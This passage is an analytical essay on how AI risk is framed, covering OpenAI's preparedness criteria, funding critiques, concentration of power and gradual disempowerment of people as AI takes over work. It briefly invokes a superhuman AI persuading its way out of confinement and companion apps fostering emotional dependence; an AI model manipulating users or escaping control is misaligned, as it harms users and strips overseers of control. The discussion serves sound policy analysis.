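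Company rules have had the same gap. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Dependence that builds up over months of pleasant conversation would probably fail at least one of those criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same update because it did not meet the criteria, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought a serious mistake. But even the old persuasion category reserved its highest level for content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. That is closer to Vinge's superhuman prisoner talking its way out than to a user growing dependent on a companion app.

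In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp blame money as well as words for the focus on distant risks. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also argue that distant risks are convenient for companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. They suggest that emotional manipulation is neglected as a result. The funding is real, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on manipulation. Since July, fear of losing control of AI has also delayed OpenAI's research, which makes that risk less convenient.

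Older texts on AI safety did discuss concentration of power. Bostrom warned that one project might come to dominate the world, and MIRI worried about what a superintelligence's operators might do with it. But the usual remedy was for a careful group to build superintelligence first, which would also concentrate power. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further than most of the older texts by recommending controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has objected to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". His objection may be valid even though his company would gain from looser rules.

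Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these to describe in the old vocabulary. It means that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over work in the economy, government and culture, without a machine seizing control. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and firms listen to workers and customers for similar reasons. Those reasons weaken if machines supply most of what governments and firms need. Each step may be voluntary and sensible. For example, an office saves time by letting AI draft its decisions, and saves more when officials stop reading the drafts closely, but after ten years it may have nobody left who could do the work.

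Testing models before release would not detect this, because each model could be aligned with its operator and obey every command to stop. Governments' definition of loss of control covers only the end of the process, when an office depends on AI too much to give that command. Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on the organisations that adopt AI is better, and slow diffusion would leave people more time to object. But resilience mainly protects against shocks, and a change that is convenient at every stage may never produce one. To detect such a change, researchers would have to follow the same offices, firms and courts for years and record which decisions people could still make or reverse without AI.
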